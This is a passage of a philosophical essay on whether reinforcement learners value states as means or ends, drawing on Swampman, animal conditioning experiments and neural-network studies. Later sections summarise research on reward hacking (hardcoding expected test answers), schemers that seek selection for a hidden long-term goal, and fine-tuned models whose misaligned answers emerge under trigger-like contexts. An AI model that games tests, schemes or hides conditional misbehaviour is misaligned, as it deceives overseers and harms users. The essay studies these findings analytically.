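Half of the agent's value for room 1 comes from reward in that room, a quarter from reward in room 2 and a quarter from reward in room 3. If a value's origin determines what it is for, the agent values room 1 half as an end and half as a means. People can value exercise both for itself and for their health, so this isn't absurd, but it means a historical view can't sort every learned value into one category or the other.

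A more basic difficulty is that, in selected-effects theory, a trait persists because of its own effects. Room 2 led to the exit, not the number stored for it. Temporal-difference learning leaves a number unchanged when it matches the reward plus the discounted next value, whether or not the number influenced anything the agent did. If the numbers persist because they are accurate, their function is to forecast, and this is true of both agents.

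A defender could instead apply the theory to the agents' tendencies to move. If the end-reward agent chose its own steps during training, its tendency to go from room 1 to room 2 may have persisted because it led to reward. The room-reward agent never moved between rooms in training, so its tendency to do so can't have persisted because of anything that moving achieved. Strictly applied, the theory implies that this agent's walk through the corridor isn't for anything. The two agents still differ, but the difference isn't between a means and an end.

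### Swampman and the replies

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices the difference. Davidson thought Swampman couldn't recognise Davidson's friends, since he had never met them, and couldn't mean anything by his words or have any thoughts.

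Many philosophers conclude instead that the historical theory is false. Swampman gives thoughtful answers to questions, they argue, so he must have mental representations even though he has no history of selection. *What really lives in the swamp* (2025) sets out this argument. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers who want a naturalistic account of the mind, in which Swampman was the most important reason for not adopting the historical theory. Another objection, from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is that history-based theories fit poorly with psychology and neuroscience, where researchers freely posit representations.

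Ruth Millikan had described a similar accidental double in 1984, and denied that it would have beliefs, intentions or hopes. She defends this view in *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 1996), where she first asks whether the dispute is only about words. William James described campers arguing over whether a man had gone around a squirrel on a tree trunk. The man had circled the tree, but the squirrel had kept turning to face him. He had gone around it in the sense of being north, east, south and west of it, but not in the sense of being in front of it, beside it and behind it. The two senses normally coincide, so ordinary usage doesn't settle which one to apply when they don't.

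The corridor question could be verbal in the same way. When a person values something as a means, the value usually arose from what the thing led to, and would lapse if the thing stopped leading there. The corridor case separates these two features. Once we know which rewards the agents received and what each would do in every circumstance, it is hard to see what disagreement about "means" and "end" remains, unless one of the two senses serves a purpose that the other can't.

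Millikan argues that history has this role. Her first argument concerns *real kinds*, groups whose members resemble one another for a good reason, so that we can learn about many by studying a few. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one. Frogs resemble each other because they copy their genes from earlier frogs and selection removes harmful mutations, not because they all share one exact inner structure. Human beings form a real kind in the same way, and human psychology is the study of that kind. Swampman isn't a member. He and Davidson are the only members of another real kind, defined by their identical structure.

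This is a good reason to use history when classifying creatures that vary. It gives us little reason to distinguish between identical agents, because Millikan accepts that we can reliably infer Davidson's properties from Swampman's. We can likewise study one corridor agent and predict everything the other will do at level 5.

Her second argument is that without a history there is no standard of correct functioning. If Swampman's brain would make good soup, she writes, then making soup is as much its function as thinking. Nothing determines whether he is using it properly, so she concludes that he doesn't think at all. This argument bears directly on the bricked-up exit, where history provided the standard by which the end-reward agent's values misfired. But a functionalist can do without that standard and say that the agent's forecasts are now false, which requires only comparing them with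 the building.

The third argument is that Swampman's present disposition to respond to Davidson's wife isn't enough to make his thoughts about her. Millikan argues that he would fail to recognise her in a good enough disguise, and would respond in the same way to a lookalike from Australia. We have to exclude these situations as abnormal, and Millikan finds no principled way to do so without considering what the person's abilities developed to deal with. Defenders of the counterfactual-dependence view have a similar problem, since they must say which ways of cutting a link are fair tests. But they can at least state the test they have in mind, and two agents at level 5 will give the same result on any test the defenders choose.

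Butlin also accepts that, on his account, Swampman would not immediately be an agent. The qualifier "immediately" makes this easier to believe, because Swampman would start learning at once. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* defends a similar intermediate position, on which Swampman's states acquire content very soon, but only once the structures behind them persist because of a kind of cause that confers functions.

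Some defenders of the historical theory refuse to consider the example, on the grounds that their theory is about representation in real organisms and a fictitious creature is irrelevant to it (Peters 2014, *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*). This reply is reasonable for a scientific theory of animal minds, but not for a theory that is supposed to cover computer files.

Dennett rejects the requirement of a history altogether. If attributing desires to Davidson helps predict what he does, attributing them to Swampman helps just as much, so the same pattern is present in both. On this approach, the past matters only through its lasting effects.

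Another reply is that training explains why an agent came to value a room, while the agent's present organisation determines how it values the room now. Allport's banker, who still longs for the sea, fits this division. So does Dretske's distinction, because a structuring cause can explain why a state produces a certain movement without being part of what the agent is currently pursuing. Someone who takes this position can accept every fact about the corridor agents' different pasts, but has given up the causal-history view as an account of means and ends.

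### Copies, mimics and identical files

Swampman's situation is ordinary in software. Anyone can type 0.81, 0.9 and 1 into a file, and the result will match both trained tables bit for bit. Different training can easily produce identical small tables, but it would almost never give two large neural networks identical weights.

Copying raises a problem for Butlin's account in particular. He says in a footnote that his claims are about particular implementations, not algorithms. Suppose an engineer copies the end-reward agent's table onto a thousand machines and erases the original. If a system must itself have gone through the learning, none of the copies has a goal. Companies normally run trained models as copies, so hardly any deployed system would have a goal either.

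More plausibly, copies inherit the original's history. Similarly, in biology, a newborn's heart has its function because of what ancestral hearts did. A copied table also differs from Swampman because the original's training caused the copy to contain these numbers. But anyone who holds that history can pass from one system to another must say which kinds of transmission preserve it.

*Distillation*, which means training a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, shows how difficult this is. On Butlin's view, a student that learned in this way from a reinforcement learner is a mimic and has no goals. Suppose the student learns the end-reward agent's table by a supervised update:

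V(S) ← V(S) + α × (V_teacher(S) − V(S))

With a step size of 1, a single update makes each entry equal to the teacher's, which is the same as copying the file one entry at a time. With a step size of 0.5 and a starting value of 0, the student's value for room 1 goes to 0.405, then 0.6075, and gradually approaches 0.81. It is hard to believe that a student inherits the teacher's goals at the first step size but not at the second. Butlin could point out that the mimic in his example learns actions and not values, so less of the teacher's organisation reaches it. However, he excludes the mimic because its learning process ignores instrumental relationships, and so does this student's at either step size.

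Merging combines two models, for instance by averaging their weights. The average of the end-reward and room-reward tables is again 0.81, 0.9 and 1, with half of each number coming from each parent. A defender who traces values through lineages could again say that the rooms are partly means and partly ends. Averaging the end-reward table with an untrained table of zeros is harder for the defender to explain, because it gives 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5, and no training ever kept these numbers in place. If an engineer tried a hundred merges and kept the one that performed best, that would be a kind of selection. The merged values would then be for whatever the engineer was testing, even if neither parent's trainer had rewarded it.

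Identical files raise a different problem. Many storage systems save space by detecting duplicate files and keeping one physical copy under both names. Suppose a system does this with the two corridor tables and keeps the end-reward agent's copy. A user who opens the file named "room-reward" now runs numbers learned from a reward at the exit. If the physical origin of the numbers is what counts, the room-reward agent has switched from valuing the rooms as ends to valuing them as means, although the contents of its file are unchanged. If the name counts, the defender must explain how a label can determine what an agent values.

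The loss of training records doesn't refute the view, because a fact about the past can remain true after all evidence of it is gone. But if both logs are destroyed and someone shuffles the two files, nobody could ever find out which agent values room 1 as a means. A defender must accept this ignorance, and must also accept that it makes no practical difference, since both files would produce the same behavior in any machine.

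### Whether reward reveals what an agent wants

Even if history determines what a value is for, the value may not be for reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we should not assume a trained agent wants the signal that trained it. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training, and he proposes calling it a "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" suggests something desirable.

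In one example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the computations that were active at the time, which probably concerned rubbish and bins. If the AI later understands what the button does, it can see that pressing the button would make it more inclined to press the button in future. It has no reason to want that, because training never strengthened any computation aimed at the button.

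Turner argues that training can select agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness as such. He adds that selection for reward is also selection for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things.

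This is a problem for Butlin if he means that reinforcement learners want greater reward when he says it is their goal. Given his caveat, it is better to read him as giving a standard for the system's success, which makes the two positions compatible. A chess program's moves can be good or bad depending on whether they help it win, whatever computations produce them.

The red object is also a problem for selected-effects theory in general, which can partly answer it. Redness accompanied reward in training but didn't cause it, since a blue goal would have earned the same reward. The theory counts only the effects that caused a trait to persist, so it can exclude redness. It has more trouble choosing among the links of a single causal chain. In the end-reward agent's training, going to room 2 led to room 3, then to the exit, then to a reward and then to an update. Each link helped keep the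 agent's values in place, so history alone doesn't determine whether those values are for leaving the building or for getting the reward.

Turner limits his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which use the reward that follows an action to directly adjust the agent's tendency to take it. A reply to his later post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) points out that some other algorithms search through possible future moves for the ones with the highest reward, and so do maximise reward directly. The corridor agents fall in between. Their learning rule makes each stored value an estimate of future reward, but with learning off they only compare the stored values, so they would ignore a new source of reward in a side room.

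Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had argued that an agent would have to start seeking reward early in training for reward to become its main goal, and that it would not yet know what reward was. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), he notes that language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they could already have thoughts about it for training to strengthen. He still maintains that "reward hacking", such as writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program, is usually an attempt to appear to have done the task rather than to obtain the reward signal itself. A commenter on the post argues that models which want to "solve the task" by any means that would score well are already optimising for reward in a weak sense. Turner concedes that behaviour may not settle such disputes,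 because different motives can lead to the same actions.

Training can be a cause of what an agent wants, and evidence about it, even if only the agent's present organisation determines what it wants. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses training history in this way. It compares AIs that directly want whatever gets them selected in training with schemers, which seek selection only because it serves a long-term goal of their own. A schemer needs extra reasoning to check whether being selected still serves that goal. If the check never makes a difference during training, the machinery for it might gradually disappear, leaving an AI that seeks selection for its own sake. The training history would then be evidence about the AI's ends, but only because it had changed how the AI works.

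## Animal and human experiments that change the worth of an outcome

In a *devaluation test*, psychologists make an outcome worthless to an animal and then check, without further training in the task, whether the animal still works for it. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them a second type for free. They then used illness to put the experimental group off the food it had worked for, and the control group off the free food. In the test that followed, the lever delivered nothing, and the experimental group pressed it less than the control group did.

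Because no food arrived during the test, the rats could not learn that pressing now led to something disgusting. A general effect of illness, such as a weaker appetite, would have reduced pressing in both groups. Adams and Dickinson checked afterwards that the two aversions were equally strong. They got the same result whether the rats met the two foods on separate days or alternately within a session. The rats' pressing therefore depended on what the food was worth to them at the time. A cached value for pressing the lever could not have produced this result, because the rats had never pressed it and then received food they disliked.

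### Stored values and values worked out on the spot

Adams (1982) found that longer training could remove the effect of devaluing a reward. Rats that had earned about 100 rewards pressed the lever less after devaluation, but rats that had earned about 500 pressed as much as controls.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-Based Competition Between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control*, explain this by proposing that the brain has two systems for evaluating actions. One caches values, as the corridor agents do. The other stores what each action leads to and how good each outcome is, and searches forward through this model when it has to choose. In the corridor, a forward-searching agent would follow the rooms to the exit and calculate 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 for room 1, the same value that the end-reward agent has cached. If the exit then became worthless and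 both agents could register this, the forward search would immediately give 0, but the cached value would still be 0.81.

On this account, the brain relies on whichever system is less uncertain. The forward-searching system makes good use of limited experience, so it controls behaviour early in training. The caching system needs many repetitions to become accurate, but it then avoids the errors that arise in a long search. Devaluation should therefore affect a moderately trained rat at once and an overtrained rat only after it has experienced the new outcome.

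Overtraining does not always make responding insensitive to devaluation, as Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. Daw and colleagues can explain exceptions in which rats learn two actions for two different foods, because the rats then have more cached values to learn and those values take longer to become reliable. The reward schedule also matters. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) found that pressing stayed sensitive to devaluation when food depended on the number of presses, but not when it depended mainly on how much time had passed.

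Coutureau and Killcross (2003) tested whether overtrained rats had lost their knowledge of what the lever led to. When they temporarily inactivated the infralimbic region of the rats' prefrontal cortex, the rats' pressing became sensitive to devaluation again. So the knowledge had survived overtraining but no longer controlled their pressing. Checking only whether a rat knew that pressing was a means to food would have missed this change.

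### The same pairings in a different order

Overtrained and moderately trained rats differ in how much experience they have had, but Rizley and Rescorla (1972), in *Associations in Second-Order Conditioning and Sensory Preconditioning*, compared two procedures that use the same pairings in the opposite order. In both, cue B comes before a shock, and cue A comes before B but never before the shock. In *second-order conditioning*, the animal first learns that B precedes the shock, then that A precedes B. In *sensory preconditioning*, it first learns that A precedes B, while both cues are neutral, then that B precedes the shock. Either way, the animal ends up afraid of A.

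Rizley and Rescorla then presented B repeatedly without the shock until the rats stopped fearing it, a procedure called extinction. Fear of A also fell in the rats with sensory preconditioning, but it persisted in the rats with second-order conditioning, even though they had learned it through their fear of B.

The experiments measured fear by training rats to press a bar for food and recording how much they slowed down when a cue appeared. *Interactions between Pavlovian first- and second-order conditioning* (Bombace, 1982) describes the controls for the basic second-order effect. One group received cue B and the shock together but cues A and B separately, and another received A and B together but B and the shock separately. Both groups showed less fear of A than rats that received both pairings. The second group still showed a little fear of A, which suggested that B might be frightening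 in itself.

Szakmary (1979), in *Second-order conditioning of the conditioned emotional response*, examined this possibility with 80 rats, using a flashing light as B and white noise as A. The light frightened the rats before they had received any shocks. On the first day of noise-light pairings, the 24 rats given both light-shock and noise-light pairings slowed during the noise no more than rats that had never learned to associate the light with shock. On the second day, only these 24 rats showed growing fear of the noise. Second-order conditioning therefore did occur, though it was weaker than in the original experiment. Szakmary did not repeat the extinction test.

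Support for the extinction result comes from later studies. Bombace describes three experiments by Rescorla:

| Change made after second-order conditioning | Fear of B | Fear of A |
|---|---|---|
| Present B alone many times | Falls | Unchanged |
| Accustom the rats to the loud noise that B had signalled | Falls | Unchanged |
| Increase the strength of the shock | Rises | Unchanged |

Rescorla suggested that the animal remembers being afraid after the cue "without remembering the sources of that fear". Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues (2022) report in *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* that researchers have found the same contrast with food and with conditioned taste aversions. Devaluing food reduced responses to A after sensory preconditioning but not after second-order conditioning.

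Temporal-difference learning explains why the order could matter so much. Suppose the outcome is food worth 1, all values start at 0, the discount factor is 0.9 and the step size is 0.5. The table gives the cached values of A and B after enough training for B to reach 1, and after a single A-B pairing in the second-order procedure.

| Stage | Sensory preconditioning: A, B | Second-order conditioning: A, B |
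|---|---|---|
| After the first phase | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| After the second phase | 0, 1 | 0.45, 0.5 |
| After extinction of B | 0, 0 | 0.45, 0 |

In second-order conditioning, B already has value when A leads to it, so A acquires a value of 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45. Extinguishing B later doesn't change that value, because the animal doesn't encounter A during extinction. In sensory preconditioning, B has no value when A leads to it, so A acquires none. If the animal still responds to A, it must be relying on something other than A's cached value, most simply an inference from A to B and from B to food. Extinguishing B removes the second step of that inference.

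The calculation also gives one reason second-order conditioning can be fragile. Each A-B pairing without food lowers the value of B, and after a third pairing the value of A would fall to about 0.34. Gostolupce and colleagues report that responses to A do decline when the pairings continue for a long time. In one experiment, a hundred pairings turned A into a signal that the outcome would *not* come, which this simple calculation does not predict.

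The contrast has exceptions. Rashotte, Griffin and Sisk (1977), in *Second-order conditioning of the pigeon's keypeck*, trained pigeons to peck at a lit key by presenting it before a cue they already pecked at. Extinguishing the response to that first cue greatly weakened the new response. Rescorla (1979) trained pigeons with two second-order cues, each paired with a different first cue, and found that extinguishing one first cue weakened only the response to its own second-order cue. Gostolupce and colleagues list other conditions that make second-order responses depend on the first cue, such as presenting the two cues at the same moment or using two cues of the same type. We therefore can't tell what a response depends on from the name of the procedure alone.

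Dependence can even vary between responses to a single cue. When rats hear a sound that has preceded a light associated with food, they may approach the food tray, jerk their heads or rear up. Gostolupce and colleagues report that presenting the light repeatedly without food leaves the first two responses intact but abolishes rearing, which is normally a response to visual cues. Asking whether these rats value the sound as a means is therefore misleading unless we specify the response.

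These experiments also show that reward provenance doesn't determine dependence: knowing which outcome caused a value doesn't tell us whether the value still depends on it. The corridor agents received different rewards but ended with the same present organisation. In Rizley and Rescorla's two procedures, the rats learned to fear A from the same shock, through the same cue B, but their fear depended on B in only one of the procedures. A defender of the causal-history view can reply that the order of training is also part of the history, but the order affected the extinction test only because it left the rats with different associations.

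### Working for a cue in a new way

An animal that keeps pressing a lever after the outcome has been devalued may be acting only from habit. A better test is whether it will learn a new response to obtain the outcome. It has not yet formed a habit of making that response, so something about the outcome must make the response worth repeating.

Psychologists call a cue a *conditioned reinforcer* if an animal will learn a new response just to produce it. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus*, devalued the food that a cue had signalled, then tested whether animals would learn a new response to produce the cue. The animals still learned it, and they couldn't have done so while they still wanted the food, because the training came after the devaluation.

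Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, used this kind of learning to test whether A itself acquires value in the two procedures. In their first experiment, 22 rats were given A followed by B, and C followed by D, twelve times each. Over the next four days, B was followed by two sucrose pellets and D by nothing. The researchers then removed the food tray and added two levers, one that produced A for two seconds and one that produced C for two seconds. The rats pressed the two levers equally rarely. In a second session, where the levers produced B and D, the same rats pressed more for B.

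The rats did not work to hear A, which might have meant that they had never connected A with B. To check, Sharpe and colleagues returned the tray and played the cues without food. The rats spent more time at the tray during A than during C, so they had learned the connection and seemed to expect food when they heard A.

A second experiment, with 15 rats, used the same pairings but paired B with food first. The rats now pressed more for the cues linked to food, and about as much for A as for B. Rats in both experiments went to the food tray when they heard A, but only those trained in the new order would work to hear it.

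The comparison is limited because the crucial finding in the first experiment is a null result from a modest sample, and because the two orders were tested in separate experiments. The null result is more convincing because the same rats did work for B. It is also surprising, since rats that could infer food from A might have been expected to work for A. Sharpe and colleagues suggest that A doesn't automatically give access to the value of the food, perhaps because A never came before anything that was valuable at the time.

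Conditioned reinforcement is weaker evidence that an animal values a cue as an end than it first appears. Suppose a cue has a cached value of 1 and a rat presses a new lever that produces it. With the same step size (0.5) and discount factor (0.9) as before, the temporal-difference update raises the value of pressing from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45, although no reward has arrived. A forecast of reward can therefore train a new action just as a reward would. But if no food follows, the cue's value falls to 0.5, then 0.25, and it reinforces pressing less and less.

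If a rat learns to work for a cue after the food has been devalued, the cue's value no longer depends on the food's *current* worth. To show that the cue had become an end, an experimenter would also need to find that the rat kept working for it through many presentations without food. The 30-minute sessions run by Sharpe and colleagues were too short to show this and were not meant to test it. A miser's love of money passes this further test, since it persists through years of not spending.

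### When the body changes what a cue is worth

Some responses to a cue change faster than a cached value does. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that when one lever appeared, very salty water would be squirted into their mouths. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium, which they had never been before. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted salt while short of sodium.

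A cached value alone could not have produced this result. Every experience the rats had had with the lever was unpleasant, so its stored value would have been negative. Scaling that value up or down, as a change in general arousal might, would not have made it positive. The lever must have reminded the rats of something specific about salt, which their new need then made attractive.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes earlier experiments with the same logic. Researchers mixed salt with a sour or bitter flavour, and rats that were later short of sodium sought out and drank the flavour even without the salt. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) traces the idea behind such work to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who proposed in the 1980s that how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on the animal's current state, much as food tastes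 better to someone who is hungry.

These results make it harder to equate simple, automatic reactions with stored values. The rats were not planning a route to salt, and nibbling a metal lever would not have supplied any, but their reaction changed as soon as the worth of salt to them changed. The rats that drank a sour liquid with no salt in it were treating a cue for salt rather like salt itself. Someone who saw only this behaviour might conclude that the rats had come to value sourness as an end, but their interest in it depended on a temporary shortage of sodium.

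### Changing the reward and changing the route

"Cutting the link" between a thing and a further end can mean making the end worthless or making the thing no longer lead to it. Animals and people may respond to one change and not the other, because an agent can store values in an intermediate way. It can keep a table of expected visits, like Yau and colleagues' belief map, and multiply them by the current rewards when it needs a value. Neuroscientists call this table a *successor representation*.

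Suppose a person learns that a red door leads through a red hall to a prize worth 10, and a blue door leads through a blue hall to a prize worth 1. Later the person starts in the halls, without going through either door, and finds either that the prizes have swapped places or that the halls now lead to each other's prizes. In both cases the blue door has become the better choice.

| How the person evaluates the doors | Chooses correctly after the prizes swap | Chooses correctly after the routes swap |
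|---|---|---|
| Cached values | No | No |
| Successor representation | Yes | No |
| Forward search through a model | Yes | Yes |

The successor representation fails when the routes swap because its entry for the red door still lists the old prize location until the person goes through that door again.

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning*, gave people tasks with this structure. Participants changed their preferences after a change in rewards and after a change in routes, so cached values cannot be the only explanation. They adjusted more after the change in rewards, which forward search alone would not predict. The results fit a mixture of a successor representation and forward search.

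This makes it unclear which test the counterfactual-dependence view should use. A person who relied only on a successor representation would stop wanting to go through the red door if its prize became worthless, but would still want to go through it after it stopped leading to the prize. The door would look like a means on the first test and an end on the second. A natural answer is that the second result reflects an outdated belief about where the door leads, but we can give that answer only because we know how such a person would compute the value.

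Habits have also proved hard to induce in people in the laboratory. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) reported that people who trained for longer kept pressing a button for a snack after they had eaten their fill of it. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) later described, in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, five failed attempts to show that extended training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. Two were attempts to repeat the snack experiment, and the others used tasks in which people avoided something unpleasant or had to withhold responses for devalued outcomes.

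These failures weaken any direct inference from overtrained rats to human motives. Repetition alone may not explain, for example, why a sailor turned banker still longs for the sea. But the failures don't show that people lack habits, since a few days in a laboratory may be too little training and participants may guess what the test is about.

### How alike the compared animals are

The experiments firmly support the counterfactual-dependence view in one respect. Whether a response depends on an outcome is a fact about an animal now, and researchers can discover it without knowing how the animal was trained. Someone who received unlabeled rats from Rizley and Rescorla's laboratory could extinguish B and sort the rats into two groups with reasonable success. Functionalists can accept this too, since this dependence is part of how the animal's states currently work.

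But the rats being sorted match only at level 1, and only roughly. They behave alike in the situations they trained in but differently in a new one, so their brains must already have differed when the test began. Coutureau and Killcross could change which knowledge controlled an overtrained rat because that knowledge was physically present. The order of training also affects these tests through something physically present, the associations it leaves behind.

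No animal experiment has compared subjects at level 5, and it is hard to see how one could. Researchers would need two rats whose brains were identical in every connection despite different training.

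## Experiments on neural networks with matched behaviour and different training

Artificial neural networks are much easier to match than brains. Researchers can start two copies of a network from the same *weights* (the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes), train them differently and compare every weight afterwards. They can also alter the inside of a network and see how its behaviour changes. Network experiments can therefore match agents more closely than animal experiments can, although most fall well short of level 5.

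### A coin that was always in the same place

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the CoinRun agents that ran past a coin when it was moved from its usual place. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Touching it ended the episode and brought a reward of 10, the only reward available. Agents aiming for the coin and agents aiming for the end of the level would therefore have earned the same rewards. In the test, the agents still got past enemies and obstacles, so they did not miss the coin through lack of skill.

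Other agents trained on a mixture of levels. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of these levels made the agents much less likely to run past it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

An agent trained on the standard levels and one trained on the mixed levels both run to the right and get the coin when it is in its usual place, so they roughly match at level 1. They don't match at level 2, because they behave differently once the coin moves. The difference is one of degree, since even the standard agents missed the coin less often than they would have if they couldn't see it.

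These agents have a critic and a separate actor. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of the game, some with a coin and some without. Its values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no detectable difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the actor went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

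The critic learned its values from rewards for touching a coin, but those values depended on whether the agent was near a wall, and the actor pursued neither the coin nor the wall. Unlike the stored values in the corridor, which determine an agent's next move, the critic only helps to train the actor, so we can't tell from the critic what the agent will pursue.

A second game, Keys and Chests, is closer to the question of means and ends. Agents collect keys in a maze and receive a reward each time they use one to open a chest. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys they were already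 carrying.

The agents' pursuit of surplus keys could mean that keys have gone from a means to an end, or only that the agents' forecast of what keys lead to is outdated. If every key used to lead to a chest, a high value for keys was accurate when the agents learned it, and they had no further training in the new mazes to correct it. To tell which, we would need to continue the training and see whether the agents stopped pursuing surplus keys.

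### The same picture from different internals

Nobody can check how most networks behave in every situation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so the finished picture shows everything the network does.

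Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose the most interesting ones, and the program then mutated and combined the networks that generated them to make the next 15. The process had no target picture, and one of its results was a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in a standard layered form that performs the same computation. They then used *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, to train a second network with the same layout and random starting weights to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 rounds on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the two skulls looked identical.

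Each neuron responds to every pixel, so its activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures are symmetrical from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the pictures are disordered and have no left-right symmetry until the final output. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing separately in several places, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another.

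Because of this difference, changing one weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while the rest still looks like a skull. Similar changes in the gradient-trained network distort the whole picture. The researchers found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. In the evolved apple network, changing one weight only swings the stem.

To check whether the difference came from looking only at single neurons, Kumar and colleagues also looked at combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once in random directions. The second network was still less orderly than the first. They also showed that the disorder appears in networks built from a more conventional type of neuron.

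The two skull networks are equivalent at level 2, at least on the 65,536 pixels used in training and apart from tiny colour errors. They have no critics to compare, and they don't match at level 4 because their weights differ. The layout can't explain this difference, since the evolved network's computation fits into it. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such pairs as equivalent to an observer but different under intervention.

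However, the two histories differed in almost every respect. One network grew gradually as people picked pictures they liked, while the other had a fixed size and a fixed target, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Kumar and colleagues say that gradient descent need not always produce such disorder. The networks also have no goals, so the experiment supports only the general point that agents with identical behaviour can differ internally because they were trained differently. The second skull network is a mimic of the first, like the supervised mimic that Butlin says has no goals. But here a functionalist who considers internal roles could also tell the mimic from the original.

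### The same answers in a different context

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing network further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) kept the answers in the training data the same but put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example, then removed it for the test. The resulting models still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer harmful answers to other questions.

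A simpler experiment shows how selective the method is. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When "You always speak in Spanish" was added before each example, it later answered in English, often in capitals. It later answered in Spanish without capitals if the added instruction was to use them.

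Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the answers less surprising to the model. A model told to speak Spanish is already likely to answer in Spanish, so training on Spanish answers puts less pressure on it to change how it speaks in general. The meaning of the instruction matters. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented emergent misalignment, but a similarly worded one that mentioned only writing code did not.

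Earlier training can give an instruction its meaning. The researchers taught Qwen, a language model from Alibaba, to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish answers, with "You are Bob" before each one. This prefix reduced the spread of Spanish to other prompts about as much as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. Teaching the model to associate Alice with capital letters in the same way had a weaker effect.

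These models match in only part of their behaviour. Two models may both write insecure code but answer other questions differently when one learned to write it after an instruction to be evil and the other learned without that instruction. This match is weaker than level 1, because even the models' training situations differed. The experiments show that the answers a model learned to give are not enough to predict what it will do elsewhere.

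Models may also look alike on a standard test because the test is inadequate. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked fine-tuned models the usual questions for detecting emergent misalignment, then repeated the questions in a form that resembled the training data. The table gives the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers.

| Model and training | Usual questions | Questions resembling the training data |
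|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary chat examples | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, secure code | Near zero | Near zero |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison. The two models seemed to have the same general character when asked the usual questions, but a classroom request with a note about "legitimate purposes" separated them. The effect was not universal, since GPT-4o trained on the same teaching data gave only 0.3% misaligned answers to the classroom version.

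Inoculation can even strengthen a behaviour in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless personal facts that matched Hitler's biography. When they asked the models their name, using the answer format from the training data, models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Four of them never gave that name without the instruction but gave it almost every time with it. Some also gave it after an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

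*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a method that uses an invented word as the cue. Prompts containing the word brought back misaligned answers, often even when they negated the word, but the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

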